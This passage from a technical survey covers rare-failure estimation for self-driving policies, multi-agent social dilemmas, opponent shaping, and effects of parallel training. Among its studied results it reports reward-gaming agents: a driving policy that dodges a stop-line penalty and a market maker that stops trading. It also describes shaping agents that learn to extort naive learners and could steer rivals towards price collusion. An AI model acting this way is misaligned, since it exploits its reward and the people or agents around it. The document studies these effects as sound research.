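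The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the policy also fails in a way that the altered simulator doesn't make more common. Suppose it also crashes in one in a million episodes without violent braking. The 10,000 such episodes in the sample have a 99% chance of containing no crash of this kind, in which case the researcher reports half the true rate, with a small margin of error. In the remaining 1% of cases, one of these crashes appears with a weight of 2, and the estimate is about 50 times too high. The average over many repetitions is correct, but nearly every individual study underestimates the crash rate.

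The best choice of $q$ would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability in ordinary traffic. Constructing it requires already knowing the failure rate, so O'Kelly and colleagues approximated it with the cross-entropy method. This method simulates a batch of episodes, selects the most dangerous few per cent, shifts $q$ towards them and repeats. They tested the method on a simulated stretch of Californian motorway with six cars, five of which imitated drivers from traffic recordings. About 500 numbers described each episode.

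At the strictest threshold for a dangerous event, 1.3 million plain simulations gave a rate of 12.4 per million, with a standard error of 3.1. With only 100,000 simulations, the standard error was 14.1 for plain sampling and 8.9 for importance sampling. But importance sampling had already used 500,000 simulations, in 100 rounds of 5,000, to learn the distribution $q$ it samples from. Plain sampling with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 4.5, so in this case it would have been more precise for the same number of simulations.

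Importance sampling did better on a policy that drove from camera images, where each simulation took about 15 times as long. Learning $q$ took 20,000 simulations, and another 50,000 gave an estimated rate of 5.9 per 100,000 with a standard error of 1.8. The standard error from 50,000 plain simulations was 4.6, and running 20,000 more plain simulations would have reduced it only to about 3.9.

O'Kelly and colleagues report that importance sampling reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16 across thresholds for the policy without a camera. That is a small gain compared with running the simulator a thousand times faster. If a fast simulator exists, plain sampling may be both quicker and more reliable, because it doesn't depend on guessing where the failures are.

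### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It requires a safety score $f(X)$ for each episode, such as the smallest distance between the policy's car and any other. The researcher sets a series of thresholds from $L_0 = \infty$ down to $L_K = \gamma$, the level that counts as a failure. The failure rate is then a product:

$$P(f(X) < \gamma) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(f(X) < L_k \mid f(X) < L_{k-1}\big)$$

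If one episode in ten passes each threshold, six thresholds reach one in a million.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) describes a method for estimating how often rare failures happen. The program simulates a batch of episodes and sorts them by safety score. It discards the safest ones, whose scores are above a threshold, and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then makes small random changes to each copy and simulates it again, keeping only changes that leave the score below the threshold. The program repeats these steps, lowering the threshold each time, until the threshold reaches the failure level.

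If the program uses batches of 1,000 episodes, keeps the most dangerous tenth each time, and puts every copy through ten rounds of changes, it needs about 46,000 simulations to estimate a failure probability p of one in a million. The standard error is 23% of the estimate in the ideal case, where the changed copies are effectively independent. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million episodes for the same accuracy. The advantage of splitting grows as failures become rarer, because for a fixed number of samples its relative variance increases with $\log(1/p)$, compared with $1/p$ for plain sampling. Moving from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the relative variance under splitting and multiplies it by a thousand under plain sampling.

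Norden and colleagues used this approach on OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, and estimated one failure per 1,250 miles of simulated motorway. They report needing about a hundred times fewer simulations than standard methods. By then OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads, which would mean about 8,000 failures at that rate, but they note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. The estimate is compatible with this because a human driver supervises OpenPilot on the road and can step in. It covers only the software in simulated traffic, so it doesn't measure how often users have accidents.

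Splitting works only if dangerous episodes show warning signs before they fail. If a policy occasionally swerves off an empty road, those episodes look safe until the swerve, and the program may discard them at the first threshold. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples limits which kinds of failure the method finds. The small changes also tend to produce variations on failures already in the batch, so a thousand final crashes may descend from a few original episodes.

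The splitting method suits accelerator-native environments well, although *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* traces it back to 1951. In the version that *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies to driving, the program copies an episode partway through and re-simulates only the rest. This is easy when the environment's whole state is stored in a few arrays, because the program can copy the arrays and continue with new random numbers.

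### Searching with a trained adversary

A researcher can also train an opponent to make the policy fail. The policy $\pi$ stays frozen, and the adversary $\phi$ controls other cars, for instance, and earns a reward for each failure it causes. Its training aims for

$$\max_{\phi}\; P(\text{failure} \mid \pi, \phi)$$

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard tests of reinforcement learning agents detect rare catastrophic failures so inefficiently that they can create a false sense of safety, and recommends adversarial testing as a remedy. Adversarial testing searches for the worst case, so a failure it finds shows that the policy can fail but not how often it would fail in ordinary use.

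A stronger search can reveal much more. In the pricing experiments, most agents withstood a one-period undercut, but few withstood a cheater's best possible plan. Researchers could calculate that plan exactly only because the tables were small. Against a neural network, the adversary is a learning agent that may get stuck, so it may find nothing only because it is too weak.

An adversary can also succeed too easily, by ramming the policy's car from behind, which no driver could prevent, or by finding a situation so strange that it would never occur. O'Kelly and colleagues limited this in their search by keeping the other cars close to recorded human behaviour. For the camera policy, the search produced up to 18 times as many dangerous episodes as ordinary traffic, partly by boxing the car in and making the cars behind it 20% faster.

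In principle, a researcher can turn an adversary's crashes into a rate by using the adversary as the $q$ of importance sampling. If it picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ with probability $q(a_t \mid s_t)$, and an ordinary driver would do so with probability $p_0(a_t \mid s_t)$, each crash has the weight

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_0(a_t \mid s_t)}{q(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This product becomes unstable over a long episode. A ratio of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of 0.00003, and a ratio of 1.1 gives 14,000. An adversary that maximises its reward also tends to repeat whichever crash is easiest to cause. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) points out that an efficient estimate often has to cover several kinds of failure, and develops learning algorithms to do this.

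None of these methods does much to reduce the compute needed to find rare bad training runs. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated runs, so there is no obvious way to choose seeds that are more likely to produce bad ones. With splitting, researchers could in principle copy half-trained agents that look suspicious and continue training each copy with new random numbers. That would help only if bad runs showed early signs, and each copy would still need the rest of its training.

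### Three million kilometres between incidents

Gigaflow is the best-known example of brute-force simulation in driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used self-play to train a single network that controlled every moving agent, from pedestrians to lorries, in worlds with up to 150 of them. Each agent received its own mix of rewards, so some drove cautiously and others would run red lights. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km. As the driving improved, dangerous moments became scarce in the training data too, so the algorithm discarded about 80% of the data and learned from the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

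They then tested frozen copies of the policy driving with one another, counting any collision or departure from the road as an incident. On average, a car drove more than 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving at an average of about 20 km/h.

The test was easier than the training in several ways. Each world had 50 cars instead of up to 150. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, restored regular traffic lights and had the cars make 15 decisions per second instead of about three. They also added a safety margin by setting each car to perceive itself as 10 cm larger on each side, and they gave every driver a cautious driver's reward weights.

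That last change probably matters a great deal. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that in a similar self-play system, 49% of collisions involved at least one driver with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range. Only about 19% of pairs would include such a driver by chance. Filling the road with cautious drivers removes a major source of crashes, including some that a careful driver can't avoid alone.

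The policy crashed far more often among other kinds of drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested it in 44,097 recorded traffic scenes of eight seconds each, with a simple set of rules controlling the other cars. It collided 187 times in 98 hours of driving, or about once every half hour. Most were not its fault. In many scenes the cars were already touching at the start, and in many others a rule-driven car swerved into it. The researchers judged five collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. That is one every 20 hours, almost 8,000 times as frequent as the one in 17.5 years from the long test. The short scenes and the long test cover different kinds of driving, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows how strongly a crash rate depends on the surrounding traffic.

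At such low rates, errors in the simulator can outnumber the policy's mistakes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that extremely rare bugs caused most of the recorded collisions and road departures. For example, the simulator recorded some cars as leaving the road when they crossed a gap in the map less than a millimetre wide. The team repeatedly watched videos of incidents, fixed the bugs they found and trained again. This removes false alarms well, but it can't catch a bug that hides a real collision, because there is no recorded incident to watch.

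The precision of an average like 3 million km between incidents depends on how many incidents it is based on. If a test covered 30 million km and recorded ten incidents, the 95% interval for the average distance between incidents would run from about 1.6 to 6.3 million km.

### Comparing simulated and human crash rates

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025) cites two crash rates for people driving real cars. Across the United States, there is about one police-reported crash every 800,000 km, while a study of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco found one crash every 24,800 km. The two rates differ by a factor of about 30.

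Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents for 24 hours on one GPU in GPUDrive, using recorded street scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In 10,000 scenes that the agents hadn't trained on, 0.44% of agents per scene collided and 0.31% left the road. Because each scene lasts only nine seconds, the researchers estimated that this amounts to about one crash every 30 minutes. The failure rate is higher when counted by scene instead of by agent, since almost 9% of scenes contained at least one agent that crashed, left the road or failed to reach its goal.

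| Driver | Average between events | What counts as an event | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow policy | Over 3 million km | Any collision or road departure | Cautious copies of itself |
| Human drivers, United States | About 800,000 km | Police-reported crash | Real traffic |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 24,800 km | Crash in a ride-hailing study | Real city traffic |
| OpenPilot, in simulation | About 2,000 km | Safety score below a threshold | Simulated motorway drivers |
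| GPUDrive agents | About 30 minutes | Crash | Copies of themselves |

Gigaflow's average is almost four times the distance between police-reported crashes in the United States, but this doesn't make the policy a safer driver than a person. Its definition of an incident is stricter, since police never hear of many minor collisions, and on that count the comparison understates the policy's performance. Most other differences favour the policy. It receives the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars instead of having to recognise them through rain or glare. Its roads carry no drunk drivers, and every other car reacts as it would itself. (Whether a policy trained this way suits human traffic at all is a separate question.)

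A fair comparison would put both kinds of driver on the same roads and count the same events. By the rule of three, showing that a policy crashes less often than once per 800,000 km would then take 2.4 million km without a crash. Gigaflow simulates that distance in about 20 minutes at its training speed, but one real car covering 100,000 km a year would need 24 years.

### Where the reproduction failed

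In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu published an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with PufferDrive. They hope to use the policy in a real car, so they trained it on a detailed map of Tartu. They trained two kinds of network, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and each for eight to ten days on one GPU. One was trained on 630 years of driving experience and the other, a transformer, on 57, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow.

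Both networks did much worse than Gigaflow. On three sets of routes in the driving simulator CARLA, they scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99. In the recorded Waymo scenes, the transformer collided in 2.2% of cases and the other network in 4.3%, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. The gap doesn't show that Gigaflow's results were wrong, because the map, networks and amount of experience all differed. The team also didn't repeat the long test behind the figure of 3 million km.

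The individual failures are more informative than the scores:

- **Red lights.** Of 110 violations by the transformer, about 84% came from a difference in definitions. CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, and the training simulator doesn't. In the other 16%, the policy had found a loophole. The stop line covered only its own lane, so it drove around the line through the oncoming lane and avoided the penalty.
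- **Stop signs.** The training included no reward for stopping at them. In 62% of 117 violations, the policy had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24% it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it created a dangerous situation.
- **Getting stuck or lost.** The policies left the planned route in 45% of the CARLA scenarios and became blocked in 17%. In some cases the policy pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car and stopped, after which neither car gave way.
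- **Road edges.** In the Waymo scenes, the policies often drove too close to the edge, or turned away from it so sharply that the back of the car hit it.

Most of these failures are common enough to show up in a few hundred episodes, so finding them required a different simulator rather than rare-event methods. The detour around the stop line counts as legal driving under the training simulator's rules, so a billion more episodes there would not have recorded it as a violation. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights in CARLA, although Sisask and colleagues believe its traffic-light reward was very similar. They don't know why the two systems differ.

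### Failures that the simulator cannot produce

A faster simulator can tighten a bound only on failures that its rules allow. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a competing driving simulator, lists situations missing from Gigaflow's world, including construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. Driving more kilometres there therefore cannot show how often the policy would hit a jaywalker. Adding these situations helps, but developers can add only those they think of. GM's *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* gives the example of a power cut in San Francisco that disabled traffic lights and put driverless cars in conditions they had never experienced. Gigaflow's training includes episodes with every light switched off, but its long test uses working lights, so the 3-million-km figure does not cover even this foreseeable event.

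The effect on a bound is easy to calculate. Let $u$ be the share of real trips that involve something the simulator leaves out. If the simulator is accurate for all other trips, the real failure rate is

$$r_{\text{real}} = (1-u)\,r_{\text{sim}} + u\,r_{\text{out}}$$

where $r_{\text{sim}}$ is the failure rate in the simulator and $r_{\text{out}}$ is the rate on the trips it leaves out. Suppose 3 million simulated trips without a failure have bounded $r_{\text{sim}}$ at one in a million. If one real trip in 10,000 involves something missing from the simulator, and the policy fails on a tenth of those, the missing situations alone cause one failure per 100,000 trips. That is ten times the bound, and running 3 billion simulated trips instead of 3 million wouldn't reduce it.

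## Larger groups and agents that influence how others learn

Repeating a two-player game a thousand times can show precisely how two players behave, but not whether seven fishing boats would empty a lake that two boats leave well stocked. Small games with independent learners also miss deliberate influence, because none of the agents tries to change what the others learn. Fast simulators let researchers study larger groups by putting more agents in one world, and deliberate influence by training one agent on the results of other agents' entire training runs. Both methods require enough extra computation to use up the added speed very quickly.

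### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent does better by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, score it as follows, with A's score first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
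| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, they get −2 each, while if both cooperate, they get −1 each. In the iterated version, the same players meet many times and can see each other's past moves, so they can reward cooperation and punish defection. Independent learners still typically end up defecting every time.

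With more players, the incentive to defect can depend on how many others cooperate. When $k$ other agents cooperate, let $R_c(k)$ be an agent's average payoff for cooperating and $R_d(k)$ its average payoff for defecting. The group faces a dilemma if everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect, yet $R_d(k) > R_c(k)$ for some values of $k$. The motive to defect is fear of being exploited if defecting has the higher payoff when few others cooperate, and greed if it has the higher payoff when most others cooperate. A plot of the two payoffs against $k$ is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

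### Who empties the orchard

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reimplements nine social dilemmas in JAX, most of them based on Google DeepMind's Melting Pot suite. Two to seven agents move around a grid, and each sees only the cells near it. In Commons Harvest, agents earn a point for every apple they pick. At each step, a picked apple has a 2.5% chance of regrowing if at least three others remain nearby, a 0.5% chance if two remain, a 0.1% chance if one remains, and no chance if none do. In Clean Up, apples stop growing when a river gets too dirty, and cleaning it earns nothing. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for one point or join at least one other agent to mine gold for eight points each.

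On one A100 GPU, 4,096 copies of Clean Up ran at 610,000 steps per second, compared with 2,700 for one copy of the original. Guo and colleagues report that training was at least 50 times faster overall. A billion steps of the simplest game, Coins, took under three hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the training library. They extrapolated the Melting Pot times from its measured speed. Melting Pot's agents processed images, while the new agents read the grid directly, so part of the gain comes from an easier task.

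To see what produces cooperation, Guo and colleagues varied how much weight each agent gave to the others' rewards. In the middle column of the table, each other agent's reward counts half as much as an agent's own, so in a group of seven, an agent keeps a quarter of what it earns and splits the rest equally among the other six. The figures are average returns from independent learners using PPO.

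| Game (number of agents) | Own reward only | Others' rewards count half | Fully shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins (2) | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest, open (7) | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Clean Up (7) | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Coop Mining (6) | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement (5) | 105 | 299 | 505 |

Selfish agents did worst in every game. In Clean Up they earned nothing, and in the three versions of Commons Harvest they left only one or two apples on the map. But fully sharing the reward was not always best. In Clean Up, an agent with a fully shared reward can benefit from the others' work without contributing, and has trouble telling which of its own actions helped. The results at the halfway setting varied widely (a standard deviation of 340), so the best ratio for this game is uncertain.

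More restraint was not always better either. Guo and colleagues also tried penalising agents for departing from a chosen balance between their own rewards and the others'. At the most altruistic setting in the open orchard, agents left about 38 apples uneaten, more than under the shared reward, but their return was only 255. A study that measured only the remaining apples would have ranked these agents as the most successful.

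The Schelling diagrams show how many defectors a group can tolerate. Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on a shared reward with agents trained on their own. In the open orchard, one defector could do severe damage because it took the last apple in each patch. When walls divided the orchard into two rooms, doing so took more than one. In Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated. A two-player version could not have revealed these thresholds. However, the trained policies did not keep learning during the tests, and cooperators that did might have limited the damage.

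### Agents with different jobs

In the orchard, every agent has the same abilities. Al Omari and colleagues also built Craftax-Coop, a version of their survival game in which three agents with different abilities depend on one another. Only the Forager can collect food and water, only the Miner can make pickaxes, and the Warrior does most of the fighting. They can trade supplies at any distance, and they share all rewards.

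Al Omari and colleagues trained three algorithms for a billion steps each. MAPPO, a form of PPO whose value estimates use every agent's information during training, produced the most trading but the lowest final score. Its Warriors made swords from stone that the Miner had supplied. In the episodes that the researchers watched, most agents died of thirst or hunger. The agents had no conflict of interest, but failing to pass on food does harm only many steps later, which makes the mistake hard to learn from. A small immediate reward for gaining food or water, with an equal penalty for losing it, noticeably raised the scores. Training five times as long added only 2% of the maximum score. Three seeds per algorithm are too few to estimate how often such training produces a team that starves.

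In *JaxMARL-HFT*, Mohl, Li and colleagues (2025) simulate a stock exchange where traders with different goals learn at the same time. A market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one to earn the difference. An execution agent has to buy or sell a fixed number of shares within a set time at the best possible price. The researchers trained one of each against about 400 million real orders for Amazon shares from a single year.

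The market maker learned to trade very rarely. Its reward added up gains and losses without dividing them by the amount traded, so an agent that tended to lose on its trades could do better by not trading. It still lost about 0.2 ticks on average (a tick is the smallest price step), but did better than a standard market-making formula. The execution agent cut its costs by up to a fifth of a tick compared with spreading its orders evenly over time. It did worse against the trained market maker than against the formula. An exchange relies on market makers to keep trading possible, so a market maker that withdraws fails at its role even though it does what its reward encourages. Mohl and colleagues leave it to later research to study more closely how the two agents work against each other.

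### What each extra agent costs

Mohl and colleagues report training up to 240 times faster than on a CPU, but they measured this with twenty learning traders, ten of each type. With one of each type, as in their experiment on behaviour, training was 5 to 35 times faster. Their timings without learning, below, show why the two figures differ so much. In these timings, both versions of the simulator replay one historical order per step, and the CPU version uses 64 cores.

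| Traders of each type | GPU, steps per second | CPU, steps per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 351,000 | 4,900 | 72 |
| 5 | 89,000 | 334 | 267 |
| 10 | 48,000 | 114 | 424 |

With ten times as many traders, the GPU version ran 7 times slower and the CPU version 43 times slower. The GPU's speed advantage therefore grows with the size of the group, mainly because the CPU version slows down so much more. Each step on the GPU still takes longer as the group grows.

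Some simulators seem to slow down very little as agents are added. When Guo and colleagues raised the number of agents from seven to 20, the open orchard ran at almost the same speed. But Clean Up ran twice as fast with 20 agents as with seven, which extra agents can't explain, so the seven-agent and 20-agent tests probably differed in some other way. The agents also acted at random, so the tests left out the pass through a network that learning agents need for every decision. In Al Omari and colleagues' game, training slowed with each agent they added.

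Learning also gets harder as the group grows. If each agent has five possible actions, seven agents have 78,125 joint actions and twenty have about 95 trillion. Independent learners avoid this problem by ignoring the joint action, but each additional learner makes the environment less stable for the rest. Al Omari and colleagues found that the average return per agent fell as they increased the number of agents to four, even though they added more animals and enemies to match.

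### One network for the whole group

Parameter sharing is a common way to save compute. All the agents use the same network, each with its own observations, so the chip stores and updates only one set of weights, and every agent's experience improves the same policy. In SocialJax, training for a billion steps took almost as long with a shared network as with separate ones, and the learning curves were nearly identical. The saving should be larger for big networks or big groups, where separate weights would use memory that could hold more copies of the environment.

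Sharing a network also makes the agents uniform. Two agents with the same network and the same observation choose each action with the same probability. The two driving models that blocked an emergency vehicle, each following a different country's convention, could not both appear in such a group. Every agent also has the same flaws. This is realistic if one company supplies everyone's software, but a poor model of rival companies that train their own.

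Researchers can restore some variety by giving the shared network an extra input, such as an agent's role. Gigaflow's drivers differed because the network received each driver's reward weights. Mohl and colleagues instead give each type of trader its own network. Observations and actions differ in shape between types, so their program can batch only traders of the same type.

### Learning to steer a learner

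All the reward schemes in SocialJax change what the agents are rewarded for, which nobody can do to a competitor's software. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) object in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* that such methods blur the line between the dilemma and its solution. Opponent shaping leaves every agent's reward unchanged. One agent, the shaper, learns to act so that the others learn behavior that increases the shaper's reward.

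An early method from 2018, called LOLA, calculates how the shaper's policy will affect its opponent's next update. This requires knowing the opponent's learning rule, and it looks only a short way ahead. Lu and colleagues removed both limits by treating the opponent's whole training run as a game in its own right. Let $\phi_t$ be the opponent's policy in episode $t$ and $\psi_t$ the shaper's. A naive learner, meaning one that takes no account of the shaper's aims, improves its own reward $R_L$ a little after each episode:

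$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + \alpha \nabla_{\phi_t} R_L(\phi_t, \psi_t)$$

The shaper maximises its own reward $R_S$ over all $T$ episodes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_S(\phi_t, \psi_t)$$

Because $\psi_t$ appears in the learner's update, what the shaper does now affects how the learner behaves later. It may pay to cooperate for thirty episodes, at some cost, to teach the learner to cooperate, and then to take advantage of it for the next seventy. Nobody can tell whether this worked until the learner's training run is over. The procedure therefore has two loops:

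```
repeat:                                   # the shaper learns
    start a new naive learner
    repeat T times:                       # the learner's training run
        play one episode
        update the naive learner
    update the shaper on its total reward
```

### A million training runs for one shaper

Khan and colleagues applied this idea to a prisoner's dilemma on a grid, where two agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact. They updated their shaper by evolution strategies, a method that tries many slightly altered copies of a network and moves it towards those that score best. Their settings were 1,000 copies per update and 1,000 updates. Each copy faced a learner for 500 episodes of 128 steps in 50 parallel worlds. The count is then

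$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 1 \text{ million training runs}$$

$$1 \text{ million} \times 500 \times 128 \times 50 = 3.2 \text{ trillion steps}$$

Training ran for 3.2 trillion steps in about five days on eight GPUs, or roughly 7 million steps per second. One copy of Melting Pot's version of a similar game runs at 4,500 steps per second on Guo and colleagues' hardware, and at that speed the same number of steps would take 22 years. Khan and colleagues wrote their own version because Melting Pot could not run as a batch on a GPU. They also shrank the grid from 23 by 15 cells to 8 by 8 to keep the computation manageable. Their code is public as Pax, a JAX library for this kind of nested training.

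All this computation produces a single trained shaper. Training a thousand of them to find out how often the method yields an extortionist would take the same eight GPUs 14 years. Khan and colleagues averaged their main results over 100 seeds, but they kept the shaper fixed in these tests and started the learner afresh, so the results give little evidence of how separately trained shapers would differ.

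### Cooperation and extortion

The same basic method has led to very different outcomes. The table gives average scores, which are comparable only within a row.

| Game | Shaper | Naive learner facing it | Two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.98 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.0 each |
| Coin Game, Lu and colleagues | 44.3 | −24.6 | 4.3 each |
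| Prisoner's dilemma on a grid, Khan and colleagues | 22.4 | 21.5 | 5.6 each |

In the first row, the learner scored below −2, the score it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Lu and colleagues' shaper began by copying the learner's last move (tit-for-tat) until the learner cooperated. It then alternated between exploiting the learner and defecting outright, and the learner's updates were too small to keep up. Against a stronger opponent that always found its best response, the shaper settled on something close to a known form of extortion, in which the victim still does best by cooperating but the extortionist gets most of the benefit.

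On the grid, shaping helped both players. The shaper picked up most of the "defect" coins early on, which left the learner mostly "cooperate" coins. The learner earned some reward by using them and kept collecting them. Both ended with about four times what two naive learners earn. As in the other games, the shaper maximised only its own total reward, but here the most profitable way to steer its opponent also benefited the opponent.

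A shaper's behaviour also depends on its training partner. When Lu and colleagues trained two shapers against each other, the shapers scored −1.01 each, almost full cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes shapers as exploitative after training against naive learners and reciprocal after training against another shaper. But to get the cooperative result, Lu and colleagues needed a schedule in which shapers first faced naive learners and only gradually faced each other, because learning without it is unstable and depends heavily on where the agents start.

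Total scores can make extortion look like progress. In the first row of the table, the two players' combined score rises from −3.96 to −2.65 when a shaper replaces one of the naive learners, but the remaining learner is worse off. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) similarly misreads a result from the Coin Game, in which a player gets a point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin was their colour. The paper describes the shaper as guiding its partner towards socially optimal cooperation. The partner did learn to leave the shaper's coins alone more often, but it scored −24.6 while the shaper scored 44.3.

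Khan and colleagues found another problem with this game, which is that a trained shaper could grab every coin before a beginner reached it. The beginner then learned nothing, and the shaper's high score looked like successful shaping. They changed what the agents observe so that beginners could compete, and recommend checking that a new learner can still learn against an experienced opponent.

### Shaping in groups of three to five

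*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended Khan and colleagues' method to groups of three to five players in four games. A single shaper among naive learners usually raised the group's total score, but the advantage shrank as the group grew. The shaper struggled most in games where a majority has to cooperate before anyone benefits, since it then has to influence several learners at once.

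Adding shapers helped in some games and hurt in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total score was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. It fell when shapers were the majority, because they exploited the few remaining naive learners too heavily. In Snowdrift, where one player has to clear a road that everyone uses, more shapers raised the total by making it easier to leave the work to a naive learner. These experiments used five seeds, which is enough to show large differences between games but not how reliably a given mix of players cooperates.

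### Cheaper shaping since 2025

Newer work avoids the nested training runs. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a method called Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced in 2025. It changes only the advantage that PPO uses to judge agent $i$'s action at time $t$:

$$A^*_i(t) = A_i(t) + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \left( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_i(k) \right) A_j(t)$$

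The inner sum measures how well the episode has gone for agent $i$ so far, $A_j(t)$ is the action's advantage for agent $j$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. For example, if $\beta\gamma = 1$ and an action has an advantage of −0.3 for agent $i$ and 0.5 for agent $j$, an inner sum of +2 gives an adjusted advantage of $-0.3 + 2 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, so agent $i$ learns to help. An inner sum of −2 gives −1.3, so it learns not to. The rule resembles tit-for-tat, works with more than two agents and needs little more computation than ordinary PPO. But it requires an estimate of how well each action turns out for the other agents, which a rival company would not normally provide.

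Shaping also works between language models, at least small ones. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of two-billion-parameter models to play repeated games. The shaper exploited its opponent in three competitive games and improved the outcome for both players in two cooperative ones. The opponent updated only five times per shaper update, compared with 500 in Khan and colleagues' grid game, so these results show influence over a much shorter stretch of learning.

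A capable agent acting purely in its own interest could improve safety by leading a group out of mutual defection, without anyone redesigning the others' rewards. But the ability to shape how others learn also threatens any system that keeps learning after release. Lu and colleagues suggest trading models and recommendation systems as future targets for shaping. A seller that could shape its rival might teach it to keep prices high.

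Switching off learning is only a partial defence. In one of Khan and colleagues' tests, the opponent stopped updating after two episodes. The shaper detected the change and switched to exploiting the frozen policy, scoring −0.8 to its opponent's −2.0. A policy frozen before the two agents interacted could not be shaped, but it could still have weaknesses that a learning opponent would find.

### Questions that remain out of reach

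Simulating a large group is now much easier than training one. In *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) used MAPPO to train agents on a small grid to spread out over a set of targets. Even with two billion interactions, MAPPO failed with only eight agents. Their method handled 128 by training a single agent to reach any target and then calculating which agent should go where. This works because the agents share a goal and barely affect one another's movements. The method therefore doesn't apply to fishers who deplete a common stock or sellers who undercut each other, which are the cases that matter most for research on conflict and collusion.

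It is therefore unknown whether the thresholds in SocialJax scale with group size. One defector among seven ruined the open orchard, but the experiments don't show whether one would be enough in a group of 700, whether it would take a hundred, or whether only part of the orchard would fail. It is also unknown whether a few shapers could steer a market of a hundred separately trained firms, since the published tests stop at five players, and the shapers' effect was already weakening by then.

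Measuring how often a large group fails is harder still, because each group counts as only one observation. At three hours per run, a thousand runs of Coins, which has just two agents, would occupy one GPU for 125 days, or a hundred GPUs for little more than a day. With a hundred agents that each have a separate network, each run would need far more compute, and researchers would first need an algorithm that learns at all in a group that large.

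## How parallel training can change the behaviour being studied

A researcher who runs a thousand copies of a market on a graphics chip can train a separate pair of sellers in each copy, or train a single pair on all the copies and pool the data. Separate pairs learn as they would have alone, but pooling changes how much data goes into each update and how often the sellers update. It can also change which partners they face. In pricing experiments, changes like these have determined whether prices ended up high or competitive.

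### Data per update

In Friedrich and colleagues' airline market, the PPO sellers trained for 1,000 episodes of 20 periods each and updated after every episode. With one copy of the market, each update uses 20 periods of experience. The table compares this setup with three ways of using a hundred copies.

| | One copy | 100 copies, same data | 100 copies, same number of updates | 100 separate runs |
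|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods per update | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Updates per pair | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Periods per pair | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Trained pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

When a pair of sellers pools its data, both policies stay fixed until all hundred copies have finished an episode. With the same total data, each seller can adjust to its rival only 10 times instead of 1,000. Keeping all 1,000 updates restores those chances to adjust but takes a hundred times as much data. Even then, each update averages over a hundred episodes, so it has a tenth of the random variation of an update based on one episode.

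The design in the last column changes none of this, because adding pairs doesn't give any seller more data per update. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* used that design for its 1,024 pairs.

PPO complicates this further because it splits each batch of data into minibatches and makes a small correction to the network after each one. Friedrich and colleagues used 10 minibatches and went through the data 20 times, for 200 corrections per update. With one copy, each minibatch holds 2 periods. With a hundred copies and the same number of minibatches, each holds 200 periods, and a run with the same total data makes 2,000 corrections instead of 200,000. Keeping the minibatches at 2 periods restores the total of 200,000, but the seller then makes them in ten updates of 20,000 each, and the data on its rival's behaviour stays the same throughout each update.

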